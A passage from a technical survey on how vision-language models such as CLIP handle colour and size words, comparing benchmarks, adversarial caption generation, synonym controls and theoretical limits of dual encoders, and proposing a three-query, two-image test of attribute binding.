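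Many Winoground items rearrange people, animals or actions, so its average doesn't measure attribute binding alone. *ColorSwap* (Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues, 2024) has 1,000 items of the same form in which only the colour words change places. On these, Zhu and colleagues report a group score of 91.1% for the language model GPT-4.1 and 30.3% for the dual encoder SigLIP-B16. SigLIP's score is not far above guessing, much like the scores of the dual encoders that had to match exchanged colours in *Auto-Comp*.

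Size words show the same problem. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tests "big" and "small" on a large CLIP model, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. The model chose the right size word for 82% of pictures with one object. When a second object was present, it was right only 33.8% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, because it usually chose the other object's size.

One explanation is that the text named only one of the objects, as in "a red strawberry and another object". If the model treats the text as a loose set of concepts, a size word that fits the unnamed object may raise the score because it matches a part of the picture that the other words don't describe.

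An ordinary size edit, like a colour edit, is harder to detect when the new word fits another object in the picture. For example, the edit might change "a small dog" to "a large dog" when the picture shows a small dog beside a large bus.

Lymperaiou and Stamou came close to testing binding by shuffling the adjectives in their queries. The effect per word ranged from 0.10 to 0.59 for the 22 sentence models, with a median of about 0.28, compared with about 3 for colour substitutions. Shuffling adjectives also had little effect on CLIP. But their captions average slightly under one adjective each, and shuffling within a caption changes nothing if it has only one adjective. If the count of changed words includes those adjectives, the effect per word is too low. Winoground and ColorSwap are better evidence because every item contains a real exchange.

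### Replacing one element of a scene

Gandhi and colleagues avoid several of the dictionary's limits by writing the captions themselves. Their framework, SCoDA, starts from the scene graphs of about 4,000 Visual Genome images, so it can test an attribute even if no caption writer mentioned it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Clean the scene graph, choose a prominent object and collect connected objects, attributes and relations one at a time.
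2. Turn the collection into simple sentences with templates, and have GPT-4o-mini, a language model, combine them into a natural caption such as "A brown dog is standing on a grass field."
3. Choose exactly one object, attribute or relation to replace.
4. Gather candidates from three sources: 15 suggestions from the language model Qwen2.5-3B, 30 from T5, a model that fills gaps in text, and up to 40 frequent words from Visual Genome.
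5. Keep only candidates that are false according to the scene graph and that two other language models rate about as probable as the original wording.

Afterwards, the researchers removed questions until text-only models did no better than guessing.

For one experiment, they gave 15 models an image with one true caption and four altered ones. They then estimated how accuracy changes with the number of objects (n_O), attributes (n_A) and relations (n_R) in the caption:

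accuracy = α + β_O n_O + β_A n_A + β_R n_R

Each β is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for one more element of that type. These are the results for questions about attributes, from captions that contain all three types:

| Model | One more object | One more attribute | One more relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | −1.2 | −4.8 | +0.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | −0.8 | −2.6 | +3.1 |
| BLIP | −0.5 | −3.7 | +1.7 |
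| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.4 | −5.4 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | −0.5 | −5.7 | +1.7 |

Each extra attribute lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 5.7 points across all the models and both kinds of caption with attributes. An extra object lowered it by at most 1.4 points. The multimodal language models were more accurate overall, but extra attributes lowered their accuracy about as much as they did for the other models.

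Part of this loss may come from the design of the questions. If the caption has one attribute, all four altered captions change that attribute, and a model that recognises that the sofa is brown can reject them all. With four attributes, the altered captions may each change a different one, so the model has to check four things. If it checked each attribute correctly 90% of the time, independently, it would get 90% of the one-attribute questions right but only about 66% of the four-attribute questions (0.9⁴). Accuracy would fall even if the model had no trouble combining attributes.

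Gandhi and colleagues avoided this objection in a separate measurement, which used no images and averaged over the altered captions. They measured the distance between the text embedding of each true caption and those of its altered versions. For CLIP ViT-B/32, with the number of words held constant, each extra attribute reduced this distance by 9.9% of its value in the simplest captions, and each extra object reduced it by 6.2%. Replacing a colour therefore moves the query less, and is harder to detect, when the caption contains many other attributes. A tester using a dictionary should report how many attributes the captions have.

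The researchers also tested each element in its own short sentence, such as "There is a dark brown sofa," by having the model choose between the true sentence and one altered version. On material with objects and attributes but no relations, CLIP chose correctly 71.6% of the time, and it lost only about 1% of that accuracy when the same replacement was in the full caption. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 92.1% on the short sentences. Most of CLIP's errors on these replacements therefore occur even without a complicated caption. This is consistent with the Winoground results, because SCoDA replaces elements rather than exchanging them.

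### Captions written to deceive CLIP

Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?*, let a language model search for edits that a particular image-text model gets wrong. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, a true caption and asked for a contradictory one that would score higher with the image. The prompt contained only the caption, not the image. An attempt succeeded if it met four conditions:

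- CLIP scored the new caption above the original.
- Three text models agreed that the new caption did not follow from the original.
- The number of word changes was less than half the average caption length, or about five words.
- The caption followed the remaining instructions, which ruled out simple negations such as "no" and "not".

The table compares the results on COCO with two of the rule-based noun replacements from *RoCOCO*:

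| Method | CLIP preferred the new caption | All four conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: random word | 24.3% | 2.0% |
| Rule: danger word | 20.2% | 7.9% |
| Language model, one attempt | 28.5% | 6.9% |
| Language model, four attempts | 37.3% | 19.2% |
| Language model after further training, four attempts | 47.9% | 42.1% |

For the last row, Ahn and colleagues had Llama write 64 alternatives for each training caption, kept a varied selection of the successful ones and trained Llama on them. They repeated the process for other targets, with success rates of 41.0% against SigLIP, 32.5% against BLIP and 36.4% against LLaVA-1.5. Captions selected to fool CLIP also fooled SigLIP 29.4% of the time, so the two models share many weaknesses.

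The 42.1% is the share of captions for which a language model trained to deceive CLIP found at least one successful edit in four attempts, so it does not measure CLIP's error rate on ordinary edits. On the first attempt, before this training, the language model did slightly worse than the rule that inserted danger words. Most of its later advantage came from repeated attempts and from learning what works. However, its edits were much more varied than those of the rule, which used "weapon" in more than a quarter of its captions.

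The second condition also lets through captions that are neutral rather than contradictory, such as "a man with a dog in a park" for "a man with a dog". CLIP may be right to prefer such a caption. Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the text models on more than 93% of 1,000 samples, and people largely agreed with them on 50 video captions. The researchers did not run the same human check on photographs, so some of the successes on COCO may be true captions.

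The results don't show how often a colour or size edit misleads CLIP. One version of the prompt required a replacement adjective, but the reported rates combine different kinds of edit. Prompts that left the choice of edit open worked better than those that specified it.

### Contradictions with an explanation

Gordon, Bitton and colleagues (2023), in *Mismatch Quest*, generated false captions for a different purpose. They wanted to train a model to explain what is wrong with a caption and mark the relevant part of the image. Their method has four steps:

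1. Label the parts of speech and choose an object, attribute, action or spatial relation to contradict.
2. Have PaLM 2, a Google language model, write the false caption, an explanation, the phrase that is wrong and a label for the relevant part of the image.
3. Use a text model to check that the false caption does not follow from the original and that the explanation does.
4. Have an object detector draw a box around the relevant part of the image.

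In one example, a glass of "blue liquid" becomes a glass of "red liquid", with the explanation "The liquid is blue, not red". The third step kept 77% of the material, and the finished collection has about 3 million items. The researchers inspected 300 of them by hand and found 91% valid.

Some of the printed examples are doubtful. One changes "joker" to "clown" in a description of a person's costume, but "clown" may still be acceptable. Another changes a kitchen's refrigerator to a toaster, but the kitchen may also have a toaster that the caption doesn't mention, and checking one text against another can't reveal that.

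Such errors matter less in training than in testing. A model trained on the unfiltered material judged whether captions matched their images with 74% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained on the filtered material.

Exchanged attributes were difficult here too. When several details were wrong, the trained model often found only one. Gordon and colleagues propose adding training examples in which "a white dog and a black cat" becomes "a white cat and a black dog".

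### Choosing between a dictionary and a language model

The main advantage of a language model is that it can make a wider range of edits than replacing one word. It can turn "a puppy" into "an old dog", change white hair along with a man's age and choose the sense of "light" that suits a jacket. People's ratings of ChatGPT's edits in *SugarCrepe* showed a smaller gain in fluency for simple replacements.

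Lymperaiou and Stamou prefer dictionary edits because they are controllable, traceable and the same each time, while a language model's output varies. Their objection to variation is only partly right, because a tester can save and publish the generated captions so that anyone can run the same test on another model. Repeating the procedure on new captions is harder, especially if the company that runs the language model has changed or withdrawn it. Dictionary edits can also vary between runs, since the 2022 program chose some replacements at random.

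A stronger reason to use a dictionary is that a result can be traced to a single change. In one long description of a red truck, Ahn and colleagues' language model added a cracked windscreen, changed "many cars" to "few cars" and made a building dilapidated. CLIP scored the new description higher, but it is unclear which change was responsible. Restricting the language model to one attribute, as SCoDA does, largely solves this. Recording the changed phrase, as in *Mismatch Quest*, makes the edit easier to check.

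Looking up "small" in a dictionary also takes almost no computation, while SCoDA may consider 85 candidates for a single replacement and score the plausible ones with two language models. A short list of approved replacements is therefore the better choice for common colour and size words. It makes sense to use a language model for the captions that the list can't handle, and to have a person compare the results with the photographs.

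A program can create a test of attribute binding by finding a caption with two objects of different colours and swapping the colour words, so that "a red cup beside a blue plate" becomes "a blue cup beside a red plate". This requires neither a dictionary nor a language model. The program should skip captions where the swap would be implausible, such as "a green lawn beside a black car".

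## Whether reacting to an edit shows a grasp of meaning

Changing "a large red bus" to "a large blue bus" does not by itself show whether a model ignores colour or understands it, although testers usually hope to conclude the first if the results stay the same and the second if they change.

### What each conclusion needs

Written out in full, the argument from an unchanged result is:

1. The altered query is false of the target image.
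2. A model that used colour would therefore give the target a lower score.
3. The tester's measure would register a lower score.
4. The measure registered no change.
5. So the model doesn't use colour.

Premise 1 can fail if there is a blue bus in the background, and premise 3 can fail if the target leads by so much that its score drops but its rank doesn't. Checking the picture fixes the first problem, and recording scores as well as ranks fixes the second. Premise 2 is harder to check. If there is a blue van on the street, a model that detects colours without tying them to objects may raise the score for the van as much as it lowers it for the bus. The score then stays the same even though the model uses colour.

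The argument from a changed result is:

1. The target's score fell when "blue" replaced "red".
2. Only the change of meaning could have lowered it.
3. So the model registered that the bus is not blue.
4. A model that registers this understands colour words.

This argument is weaker, mainly because of premise 2. The edit changes the wording as well as the meaning. The new word may be rarer, or the new phrase may hardly occur in the training data, and either could lower the score. The fourth step is also doubtful, because the edited query may move away from red buses without getting closer to blue ones.

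In a modest sense, a model can be said to understand queries if it treats those with the same meaning alike, treats those with different meanings differently, and connects each one to the right pictures. Reversing an attribute tests only the second condition.

To defend premise 2, the tester needs a control, which is an edit that changes the wording about as much but keeps the meaning. For a size edit, "a big red bus" is a good control for "a small red bus". If s(q) is the target's score for query q, the tester can calculate:

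drop after the altered query = s(original) − s(altered)

drop after the synonym = s(original) − s(synonym)

difference between the drops = s(synonym) − s(altered)

Only the difference between the score drops caused by the altered query and by the synonym is evidence of a response to meaning. If the altered query lowers the score by 0.05 and the synonym lowers it by 0.04, that difference is 0.01. The 2022 Athens experiment had no synonym control.

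### How far rewording alone changes the results

Tran and Rossetto measured how much rewording alone changes search rankings. They took 190 queries from TRECVID, a series of video-search evaluations, and made three classes of edits. The first changed spelling, capital letters and punctuation. The second reduced a query to its nouns or keywords, sometimes in a different order. The third used synonyms and paraphrases. They ran the edited queries on seven versions of CLIP and compared the rankings with those for the original queries.

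Their main measure is based on rank-biased overlap, a standard way to compare two ranked lists. It compares the first result of each list, then the first two, then the first three and so on. At each depth k it works out what share of the results the lists have in common, and then it takes a weighted average of the shares:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(k−1) × |A_k ∩ B_k| / k

Here A_k and B_k are the first k results of the two lists, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly the weights shrink. Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The formula in the paper divides by k an extra time, which must be a misprint, since identical lists would then score only about 0.05.

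Suppose the top two results swap places and the rest stay the same. The old and new lists differ at depth 1 but contain the same results at every greater depth. The overall overlap is 0.5 with p = 0.5, but 0.99 with p = 0.99, the value Tran and Rossetto use. At that setting, depths 1 to 10 carry only about 10% of the weight, so the measure mostly reflects agreement further down the list than most people look.

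Instability is 1 minus the overlap. Its baseline in the statistical model is 0.568, far more than minor reordering of the top results could produce. The version of CLIP that uses a large language model as its text network performed best on synonyms and paraphrases.

A second measure, the brittleness index, relates instability to how far the edit moved the query's embedding:

brittleness = log (instability × average distance between different queries / distance between the original and edited query)

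Suppose the average distance between different queries is 0.5. A synonym moves the query by 0.10 and causes an instability of 0.6, which gives a brittleness of log(3), or about 1.1. A full stop moves it by only 0.01 and causes an instability of 0.2, which gives log(10), or about 2.3. The full stop changes the results less but has the higher brittleness, because such a small movement should have changed almost nothing. In the real results, brittleness was also highest for trivial edits such as punctuation.

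For attribute tests, instability is a more useful measure than the brittleness index. The index shows only whether the ranking changed more than the movement of the embedding would explain. But when a synonym moves the embedding a long way, that movement is itself the error, so a low brittleness score for synonyms doesn't mean that the model handles them well.

Tran and Rossetto didn't test antonyms or changed colours, so their findings can't show how much more a change of meaning would have altered the retrieval results. They do show that a large change in retrieval results is, on its own, poor evidence that a model has understood the new word.

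### Brown, blue and chestnut grass

Kamath and colleagues' benchmark gives each image three captions: the original, a hard negative that is false, and, as a control, a hard positive that changes the wording just as slightly but stays true. In their best-known example, a picture of brown grass, CLIP scored "brown grass" 0.236, "blue grass" 0.240 and "chestnut grass" 0.249. The false caption scored higher than the original, though only by 0.004.

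A version of CLIP trained on hard negatives scored the same captions 0.152 with "brown", 0.143 with "blue" and 0.134 with "chestnut". Changing "brown" to "chestnut" lowered the score twice as much as changing it to "blue", even though the "chestnut" caption was still true. A tester with only the "brown" and "blue" captions would have missed this and concluded that the training had taught the model about colour.

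The benchmark has 56,191 images. In 27,443 of them the edits replace a word, and in 28,748 they rearrange a caption with two objects. For "the crouched cat and the open door", for instance, the hard negative is "the open cat and the crouched door", and the hard positive is "the open door and the crouched cat". Kamath and colleagues use three measures:

- Original accuracy is the share of images for which the original caption scores above the hard negative. Guessing gives 50%.
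- Augmented accuracy is the share for which both true captions score above it. Guessing gives 33.3%.
- Brittleness is the share for which the hard negative scores between the two true captions. Guessing again gives 33.3%. (This is a different measure from the brittleness index of Tran and Rossetto.)

People had little trouble with the task. On a sample of 100 images of each type, two annotators agreed on the right answer for 97% of the replaced words and all of the rearranged captions.

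The table covers the 10,575 images with a replaced attribute. The third column isn't in the paper but follows from its published figures. For example, DAC-LLM ranked the original caption above the false one for 86.8% of images, but ranked both the original and the synonym above it for only 44.9%. So for 41.9% of images, only the original ranked above the false caption. Brittleness was 42.7%, which leaves 0.8% where only the synonym did. In total, the synonym ranked above the false caption for 44.9% + 0.8% = 45.7% of images.

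| Model | Original beats false caption | Synonym beats false caption | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 68.1% | 55.4% | 49.0% |
| NegCLIP | 73.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| SVLC | 83.8% | 49.9% | 48.2% |
| DAC-LLM | 86.8% | 45.7% | 44.9% |
| New model, hard negatives only | 77.5% | 65.1% | 60.8% |
| New model, hard negatives and positives | 74.5% | 73.1% | 67.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |

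DAC-LLM is among the strongest versions of CLIP on *SugarCrepe*'s replaced attributes, and it has the highest score in the first column here. But when the true caption uses a synonym, it gives the false caption a higher score more than half the time. Its high score on ordinary tests evidently depends heavily on the original wording.

Kamath and colleagues wrote one fixed synonym for each common word, which produced captions such as "ivory toilet", "ebony socks" and "ingesting woman". Hardly anyone would write these, so a low score may reflect the odd phrase, which weakens the claim that CLIP fails to connect "ivory" with "white". A reaction to the edit still doesn't show that the model understands the caption, because it may be reacting to the odd phrase rather than to its meaning.

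About 81% of the attribute items are colours, so the table mainly shows results for colour. The size items have much better synonyms, such as "big" for "large" and "tiny" for "small", but there are only about 1,400 of them and the paper gives no separate score. A separate score would be very useful because size edits had the weakest effect in both Athens experiments.

### Why training on false captions can backfire

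Training on hard negatives seems a natural remedy for a model that misses small edits. The trainer shows the model an image with its caption and a slightly altered false caption, and adjusts the model to score the true one higher. Kamath and colleagues explain why this can teach the wrong lesson:

1. Every slightly edited caption in the training data is false.
2. Training therefore lowers the score of every edited caption the model sees.
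3. The model can succeed by detecting whether a caption looks edited, without working out whether the edit changed the meaning.
4. When it meets an edited caption that is still true, it lowers that score too.

The average scores for all the replaced words, including relations such as "near", fit this explanation:

| Model | Original | False edit | Synonym | Synonym minus false edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
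| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.234 | 0.226 | 0.229 | +0.003 |
| DAC-LLM | 0.160 | 0.134 | 0.131 | −0.003 |
| New model, hard negatives and positives | 0.232 | 0.220 | 0.231 | +0.011 |

The false edit causes a drop of 0.026 for DAC-LLM, more than three times the drop of 0.008 for CLIP. But the control edit, which substitutes a synonym, causes a drop of 0.029 for DAC-LLM, so none of its extra reaction to the false edit can count as a response to meaning. For CLIP, the synonym causes a drop more than half as large as the false edit does.

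The training also lowered DAC-LLM's average score for the original captions from 0.234 to 0.160. This doesn't matter for comparing captions, but it could cause errors in any system that accepts or rejects images by a fixed cutoff score.

The explanation fits SVLC and DAC-LLM well, since both were trained on single-word replacements, but it doesn't fit every model trained on hard negatives. NegCLIP, whose false captions had shuffled words, and the new model that used only hard negatives both handled attribute synonyms better than ordinary CLIP. Their gains over CLIP were at least as large with the synonym as with the original wording, so their training seems to have somewhat improved their grasp of meaning.

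### What adding reworded captions repaired

Kamath and colleagues then trained a model on both kinds of edit. They used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to reword 591,753 COCO captions without changing their meaning, and added one false edit of each caption. Including the originals, the training set had about 1.8 million captions. The model could no longer succeed by lowering the score of every caption that looked edited.

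For attributes, both true captions won for 67.7% of images, up from 60.8% with hard negatives alone, and brittleness fell from 21.0% to 12.2%. The original caption beat the false one slightly less often, 74.5% of the time compared with 77.5%. This drop was small compared with the gain for the synonym, which beat the false caption 73.1% of the time, up from 65.1%.

Training on hard positives alone produced the opposite fault, because the model learned to ignore edits. Its original accuracy on all replaced words fell to 58.5%, below ordinary CLIP's 61.6%. Training on one type of rewording also helped little with another. Models trained only on rearranged captions or only on replaced words did worse on the other type than a model trained on both.

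The control captions in training must be similar in size to the false ones. SVLC+Pos, an earlier model, was trained on free paraphrases as well as false edits, but it ranked both true captions above the false one for only 45.0% of replaced words, compared with 44.5% without the paraphrases. Kamath and colleagues say that the paraphrases increased oversensitivity, but their figures support this only for rearranged captions. For replaced words, brittleness fell from 39.9% to 29.8%.

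The new model still performs far below humans, and training on COCO made it worse at naming the main object in ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on that task fell from 63.3% to 49.9%. Most of that drop came from training on COCO rather than from the edited captions, because a model trained on the plain COCO captions fell to 53.2%.

### Full paraphrases in *SugarCrepe++*

*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) adds a control to *SugarCrepe*. The language model Mistral 7B wrote a second true caption for each image, and two experts corrected the results. For "A tractor and two boats beside the water", the second caption is "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water". A model succeeds only if it scores both true captions above the false one.

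The table shows the results for the 788 replaced attributes. The last column, which divides the second figure by the first, shows how often a model that rejected the false caption with the original wording also rejected it with the paraphrase.

| Model | Original wins | Original and paraphrase both win | Success carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.3% | 65.6% | 82% |
| BLIP | 82.0% | 72.1% | 88% |
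| NegCLIP | 87.2% | 69.4% | 80% |
| X-VLM | 87.7% | 59.4% | 68% |
| ALBEF | 84.7% | 56.4% | 67% |

Some drop in scores is unavoidable, because the model has to get two comparisons right instead of one. But people scored 100% with both true captions, and the ranking of the models changes. X-VLM falls from first with one true caption to fourth with two, while BLIP's lead over CLIP grows from less than two points to more than six.

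Much larger models still made many mistakes. The biggest CLIP model in the comparison, ViT-bigG/14, scored 76.4% with both true captions.

Dumpala and colleagues also tested the text networks without images. A network passed if it placed the two true captions closer to each other than either was to the false one. The test is difficult because the false caption shares nearly all its words with the original, while the paraphrase may share few. CLIP's text network succeeded for 59.1% of the replaced attributes, the best text-only model for 87.1% and people for 98.3%. So at least part of CLIP's trouble with rewording arises before it compares the text with a picture.

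The paraphrases are more natural than "ivory toilet", but they change many more words than the false edits. A model that lowers its score a little for every unfamiliar word would do badly on the paraphrases even if it handled single synonyms well. A single-word control is therefore a better match for a test of one attribute, provided the synonym is an ordinary word. A follow-up, *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024), gives the same sets of captions to models that answer in words, including GPT-4o, and also varies the wording of the question.

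### When a true detail lowers the target

A score can also fall after an edit that makes a query more accurate. Ramshetty, Verma and Kumar (2023), in *Cross-Modal Attribute Insertions for Assessing the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Learning*, start from a simple rule: if a query gains more specific details of the objects in a picture, the picture should rank at least as high as before. To test CLIP against this rule, they used a program that adds attributes to COCO captions in four steps:

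1. Detect the objects in the image and their attributes.
2. Find each object's name in the caption and have BERT, a language model, suggest three words to put before it.
3. Score each suggestion by its probability p, its similarity s to the detected attribute, and the distance d between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the new caption.
4. Insert the word with the highest total, p + 5s + 5d.

For 25,010 captions, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.632 to 0.536. In one case, "A street with a mechanical sign with directions" became "A small street with a mechanical neon sign with directions", and the target dropped from 104th to 506th place.

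The term 5d makes this a partly adversarial test, since it favours words that lower CLIP's match with the image. Without that term, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.593, a fall of 0.039 instead of 0.096, so about 60% of the original fall came from choosing words that CLIP handles badly.

Some of the remaining fall may be justified. The program inserts a word similar to the detected attribute, and that word may not be quite true of the object. For example, it might detect a "narrow" street and insert "small". The rule is also less safe for gradable adjectives, because another image can fit "small" better than the target does, even if the word is acceptable for both. In a check of 100 captions, people rated the quality of the expanded captions at 4.07 out of 5 and the originals at 4.12, so most of the additions were probably reasonable.

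The experiment usefully complements the synonym test. If adding "red" to a caption about a red bus can lower the image of the bus in the ranking, then a drop after replacing "red" with "blue" can't be interpreted without a comparison.

### Whether one shared embedding space is enough

All these failures could come from training, and better training could then remove them. Tran and Rossetto mention a more pessimistic possibility. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that no system that compares one text embedding with one image embedding by cosine similarity can do everything people want of it. They list four abilities: recognising basic content, binding attributes to objects, representing spatial relations and handling negation. They state in the abstract that no such system can have any two of these, but in the proofs they try to show only that the first ability conflicts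 with each of the other three.

For attribute binding, the proof takes four steps:

1. An image of a car and a ball must be close to both objects and far from everything else, so its embedding is the sum of the embeddings for "car" and "ball", scaled to length 1.
2. The embedding of a red car is that of a car, slightly reduced, plus a small step p in the direction of the text "red". If cars and balls are equally related to redness, a red ball gets the same step. Black objects get a step q in the direction of "black".
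3. Before scaling, an image of a red car and a black ball therefore has the embedding (1 − δ)(car + ball) + p·red + q·black, where δ is a small number.
4. An image of a black car and a red ball has exactly the same embedding, because the sum contains the same terms.

The crude model that averages the word vectors of "red cup, blue plate" has this weakness. The conclusion follows if every image's vector is exactly such a sum, but the first step doesn't establish that. The stated requirement is only that an image containing a car should score higher with "car" than with the name of an object that isn't there. The sum meets this requirement, but so do many nearby vectors.

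A small construction shows the gap. Let u be the sum from step 3, scaled to length 1, and let w be a direction at right angles to all the object and attribute embeddings. Such a direction exists if the space has more dimensions than there are objects and attributes. Now place the two images at

red car, black ball: √(1 − ε²) u + ε w

black car, red ball: √(1 − ε²) u − ε w

With ε = 0.1, the cosine between the two embeddings is 1 − 2ε² = 0.98, so they are no longer identical. Their scores for "car", "ball" and every other single word shrink by the same factor, about 0.995, so the order of the scores doesn't change. If each caption has the same embedding as its image, the right caption scores 1 and the caption with swapped colours scores 0.98. A shared space can therefore represent both the objects and the binding in this example.

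Kang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They add random noise to the embeddings in a simulation and find that the cosine between the two images stays at about 1. But their own condition requires only a value below 1, and random noise is a poor model of a direction that training could develop specifically to record which object has which colour.

A later paper, *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026), argues that any rigorous limit must be conditional, and gives one. If two captions with exchanged attributes must both lie within δ (not the δ used above) of a point that is neutral about the pairing, the margin by which a model can tell the bindings apart is at most 2√(2δ). This bound is 0.2 for δ = 0.005 and shrinks towards zero as the captions move together. Requiring similar sentences to have similar embeddings therefore makes binding harder but not impossible.

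Experiments on CLIP also count against the pessimistic reading. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained linear classifiers to predict the colour of a named object from CLIP's embedding of a scene with two objects. On CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with coloured shapes, the classifiers were right 96% of the time from image embeddings and 100% from text embeddings. They were tested on combinations of colour and object that were absent from the training examples.

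A classifier that knew only which two colours were present could be right half the time, so the 12% or so expected from choosing at random among the eight colours is too low a baseline. Koishigarina and colleagues made a stricter comparison by training networks to recognise colours without tying them to objects. Classifiers on those networks' embeddings reached 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's figures are clearly higher, so its embeddings contain information about which colour belongs to which object.

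The text and image networks encode this information differently, so comparing their embeddings directly makes little use of it. Koishigarina and colleagues left both networks unchanged and multiplied the text embeddings by a single matrix, which they trained on captions with exchanged attributes. On CLEVR, accuracy at choosing the true caption over the exchanged one rose from 58% to 95%. Detecting edited text can't easily explain this gain, because "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" are equally ordinary captions.

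For simple scenes at least, this result contradicts Kang and colleagues' claim that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings can't restore the missing ability. The gain was smaller on ordinary photographs. *SugarCrepe* scores rose from 62% to 74% for exchanged items, but only from 80% to 82% for replaced items. *SugarCrepe*'s captions have no synonym controls, so some of the improvement may again come from recognising edits.

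Kang and colleagues also propose a practical remedy that doesn't depend on their proof. They keep CLIP's separate embeddings for each part of the text and each patch of the image, compare every text embedding with every image embedding, and feed the grid of similarities to a small network. This raised accuracy on a four-choice binding test from 20.2% to 39.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Using more than one embedding each for the text and the image evidently helps, but the method still gets most of the questions wrong.

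Even a sound version of the proof would have little bearing on ordinary substitution, because replacing "red" with "yellow" puts a different term in the sum, which changes the embedding. The theory would predict that dual encoders can pass substitution tests but fail tests that swap the positions of two colours.

### A test with three queries and two images

A better test combines an altered query, a control that keeps the meaning, and a second image that fits the altered query. Suppose the target shows a large red bus, and the second image shows a large blue bus on a similar street. The tester scores both images with three queries. These scores are invented:

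| Query | Red bus (target) | Blue bus | Target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "a large red bus" | 0.33 | 0.27 | +0.06 |
| Control: "a large bus that is red" | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Altered: "a large bus that is blue" | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.05 |

The altered query lowers the target's score by 0.06, but the control lowers it by 0.03, so half of the fall could be due to the rewording. The target's lead over the other image is more informative, because a general reaction to the wording affects both images' scores and largely cancels out. The lead hardly changes with the control and reverses with the altered query, as it should.

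The control changes the form of the phrase to avoid rare colour words like "crimson" and "chestnut". The altered query uses the same form, so it differs from the control by only one word. For size, the tester can use "big" as the control for "large" and "small" as the altered word.

Each query has two possible winners, which gives eight outcomes:

| Original | Control | Altered | What the outcome would mean |
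|---|---|---|---|
| target | target | second image | The response follows the meaning for this pair of images |
| target | target | target | The attribute has too little weight, or the target matches any query about a bus better |
| target | second image | second image | Rewording alone changes the result, so the altered query proves nothing |
| target | second image | target | The control is faulty or the model is unstable |
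| second image | second image | second image | The second image matches any query about a bus better, or the attribute has too little weight |
| second image | second image | target | The model connects the colours with the wrong images, or the images have the wrong labels |
| second image | target | either | The model fails on the original wording, and rewording alone changes the result |

Only the first row counts as a pass. Random scores would produce it one time in eight, and a model that ignores the attribute can't produce it. To interpret the second and fifth rows, the tester can run "a large bus" on both images and see whether one scores higher without a colour word. The share of each type of failure is worth reporting along with the pass rate, because a model whose results usually fall in the second row needs to give colour more weight, while one whose results usually fall in the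 third needs to become less sensitive to wording.

A pass still doesn't show that the model ties the colour to the bus, because each photograph may contain only one of the two colours. To test this, the tester can use a target image of a red bus beside a blue van and a second image of a blue bus beside a red van. Both colours then appear in both images, so the model can pass only by telling which vehicle has which colour.
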